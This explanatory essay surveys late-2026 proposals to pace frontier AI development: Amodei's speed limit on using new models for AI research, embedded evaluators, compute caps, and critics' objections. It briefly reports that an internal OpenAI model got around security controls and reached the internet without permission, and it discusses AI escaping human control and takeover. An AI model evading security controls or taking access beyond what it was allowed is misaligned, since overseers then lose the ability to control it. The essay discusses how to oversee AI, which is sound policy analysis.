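akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signers made on 28 July, counts 1,134 people, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

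The signers disagreed about whether anyone should slow down. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", and David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song of Meta called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be needed, but wanted the tools ready because nobody could design them well in a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google signed for much the same reason but warned that a careless attempt could do more harm than good.

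Only 70 signers left comments, so the comments can't show which view was most common. The statement is good evidence that many people who build frontier models want somebody to be able to slow development, but weak evidence that they want a slowdown now.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now. They would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order:

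1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its systems and staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

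Amodei wants embedded evaluators to watch how a company trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. They could notice, for example, that researchers had switched off a monitoring tool to save time. A tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks could not discover this by testing the model.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a U.S. law. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build AI safely. But he now thinks developers need both to steer and to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

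The law would rest on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed third party tests the models and can block both their release and internal training.
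- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires the access that Anthropic now gives voluntarily.
- **A speed limit.** A company has to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** Once models reach set levels of capability, a company can't train or deploy a model whose safety and security have not kept up.

This is stricter than the aviation-style proposal of June, under which the government could block only deployment. A government that can block internal training can impose a halt, though only on one company at a time and for a stated reason. Amodei's objection to a pause is therefore to stopping all companies at once, regardless of their safeguards.

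*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested Congress let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. He was also open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. He preferred to make training depend on safeguards, because a company could then move faster by making its models safer.

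### How would the speed limit work?

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate on pacing. Amodei does not want to ban this use outright, since companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as filtering data.

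Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a rule under which a company that has trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use that model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Research would not stop during the wait, because the company could keep using its previous model. Suppose that research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of *W* days, the company then completes work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the time lost is:

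delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The table gives this delay in days for each new generation. The last column is the maximum number of times a year that one model could help build the next, even if training took no time.

| Waiting period | Research 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.7 | 7 | 12.6 | 26 |
| 60 days | 20 | 30 | 54 | 6 |
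| 90 days | 30 | 45 | 81 | 4 |

If new models are only slightly better at research than old ones, the rule has little effect. It has the most effect when each model is a large improvement and generations follow one another quickly, which is when people would have the least time to react. That is a sensible feature in a safety rule. But a 14-day cycle could still produce 26 generations a year, far too many for anyone to study each model properly.

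Somebody also has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing perplexity as a yardstick. In its usual sense, perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text, so better models have lower scores. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among eight equally likely words.

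Measuring perplexity takes little compute and works for models at any level of ability, but an average over ordinary text is a poor guide to particular abilities. Later training, tools or more copies working together can make a model much better at research without lowering its perplexity, so a regulator that relied on perplexity alone could miss these gains.

A test of research ability would fit the rule's purpose better. Anthropic already gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic points out that the size of these gains depends on how much the starting code can be improved. A regulator would therefore need a range of such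 tasks and would have to replace them as models mastered them.

The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If a company could compare each model with its predecessor, it could make ten small improvements in a row and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

Under Anthropic's version of the rule, safety and security teams can use a new model immediately. This exception is valuable because AI systems have started to do useful safety research. In one experiment, two researchers spent a week studying how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But work on supervising and training models can also make them more capable,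 so a company could describe a lot of capability research as safety research. To catch this, embedded evaluators would have to read what researchers were asking the new model to do.

### What have the companies done so far?

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes three measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November. The main training run for its next models, planned for November, will not start before January, a delay of six weeks or more. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for 14 days in research on making future models more capable.

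Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Johnson reports that the company has given model access to embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, so it is somewhat better evidence that a company will slow down before something goes wrong.

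Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the limits to evolve, and they want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

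The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair criticism of a limit that can always move. But the requirement to show safeguards could be a real limit if someone other than the developer judged whether they were sufficient.

OpenAI's other plans make that judgment urgent. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, while the company looks for ways to keep people involved in the cycle of self-improvement. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei asked for a speed limit, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the large advance in its Gemini models.

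### Is this slow enough?

Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. If AI escaped human control after six more generations, six waits would gain only 84 days. This overestimates the gain because it assumes that no research happens during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be 42 days by the formula above. Under the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain six to nine months.

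Amodei supports the longer wait only if a law imposes it on everybody. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He belongs to a group that wants OpenAI and Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which its supporters call SURA. Scott Alexander has argued against this position, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have replied to him.

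Favaro and Clark answer that a company that stopped alone would mostly change which company was in the lead. That is a reasonable argument against a long halt by one company, but it is less persuasive against a 60-day wait, during which the company could keep using its old model for research and selling its current products. Anthropic could try the 60-day wait once and publish what it lost by waiting.

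*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the strategy behind the plan. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them. As an example, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, the other companies usually take an interest in that practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's success also draws its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence, and that its standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right about that standard, copying it would not make the rest of the industry safe enough.

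Some evidence supports Amodei's account. OpenAI published its proposal within hours of his, and the White House Accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. But this shows only that companies copy one another's practices. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on misalignment support Mowshowitz on whether the practices are good enough. Amodei's case for continuing at a slower pace also depends on the claim that the right choices can make the risks very small, which he asserts more than he argues for.

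Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project set out a stricter plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, which includes safety. Pacing would reduce the share for capability research to 19% and raise the shares for serving customers to 51% and for other research to 11%.

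They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They expect that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. A cap on compute is easier to audit than a judgment about safeguards. But it doesn't depend on how safe a company's models are, so it lacks the incentive that Amodei wants. A percentage cap also allows more compute as a company buys more chips.

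Miotti's group ControlAI wants limits that bind developers worldwide, which an American law would not provide. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six generations of waiting could use up most or all of the lead. Amodei would answer with his third step and tighter export controls. Still, without China, an American speed limit can gain months but probably not years.

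### Should a leading company set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei is sincere but does not think he should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

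Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. But banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and a bank that obstructs them can face heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that legal backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

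Pay makes the problem worse. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company employees working beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and may hesitate to offend a future employer. The money to match those salaries would probably come from people who have invested in the company.

In November Amodei answered part of this criticism by proposing to make embedded evaluators compulsory. That would give them legal backing but would not settle who pays them. Congress could charge the companies a fee, have a public agency use it to pay the evaluators, and bar evaluators for, say, two years from working for a company they had evaluated. Banking regulators have similar rules for some of their examiners.

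Others question Amodei's motives. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the June statement was a genuine call to slow down and said of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." An article from Fudan University describes the policy proposals he made that month as partly "a strategic instrument for building corporate credibility". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced its delays in November. Investors evidently did not expect the delays to hurt the company much, though other factors may have affected the shares that morning.

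A speed limit might hurt the leader more than its rivals. If it applied only to models more capable than any existing one, the leading company would have to wait while the others caught up. Rules on testing hurt smaller companies more, because a large company can more easily afford to comply. Motives matter most where Anthropic has influence over the details, as it did with the October draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Anthropic's lobbyists will show Congress which version the company means when they comment on the text of a bill.

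### Could pacing go too far?

Not everybody in the industry wants to slow down. Parekh says that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei's September plan within hours, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Even some signers of the July statement were wary: Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors continued, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands.

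Bostrom supports having the ability to pause briefly, but he fears that restraint could become permanent. The waiting period is fairly safe from this because it ends on a known date unless the agency extends it. The fifth principle is riskier because a company that could not show matching safeguards would have to wait until it could, and a cautious agency might never be satisfied. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting how often the agency may extend a wait, requiring it to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court.

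When signing, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised a problem that is more likely to arise soon. Rules that cover only public models could push the most advanced systems out of outsiders' sight. Amodei's November outline addresses this better than most existing rules do, because it covers internal training and use.

### Does pacing escape the false-control objection?

The objection to a moratorium can also apply to pacing. The table compares what companies have done with what Amodei and others have proposed.

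| Measure | What it stops | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | One company's next large training run | Anthropic | Anthropic decides |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Capability research with its newest model | Anthropic, and evaluators if it gives them the records | Evaluators can report it |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | The same research at every U.S. frontier company | Evaluators and an agency | Depends on the penalties Congress sets |
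| Proposed safety thresholds | Training or use of models without matching safeguards | The agency or licensed testers | The agency blocks the model |
| Proposed cap on research compute | Capability research above a set share | An independent auditor | Depends on the law or agreement |

The voluntary measures stop very little development. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, a six-week delay to large runs would set progress back by about two weeks. Moving more than 100 people to safety work may slow Anthropic more than the delay does. Amodei calls the measures experiments, and the company can end them at any time.

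The coverage could easily lead people to believe that Anthropic had stopped more than it had. Johnson's article conflates the training delay with the pause on releases. Its headline announces a six-week delay for Anthropic's "latest frontier model", but the six weeks apply to a model that the company has not begun to train. The headline on Nolan's article also describes a pause on the release of the next model. A reader could conclude that Anthropic had finished a dangerous system and withheld it for six weeks, when the company had postponed a training run and was still using its existing models for research.

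There is less evidence that the voluntary steps are making anyone neglect stronger ones. Amodei announced them and asked Congress for a law in the same essay, and safety campaigners criticized the voluntary steps within two days. Some legislators may still decide that companies that slow down voluntarily don't need a law.

A law like the one Amodei describes would answer much of the objection, because an outsider could stop a particular model and the company could not overrule the decision. The law would still not bind Chinese developers or recall open-weight models, and its thresholds would be only as reliable as the tests behind them. Congress has not passed such a law. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether its safety and security have improved enough to start training the next model.
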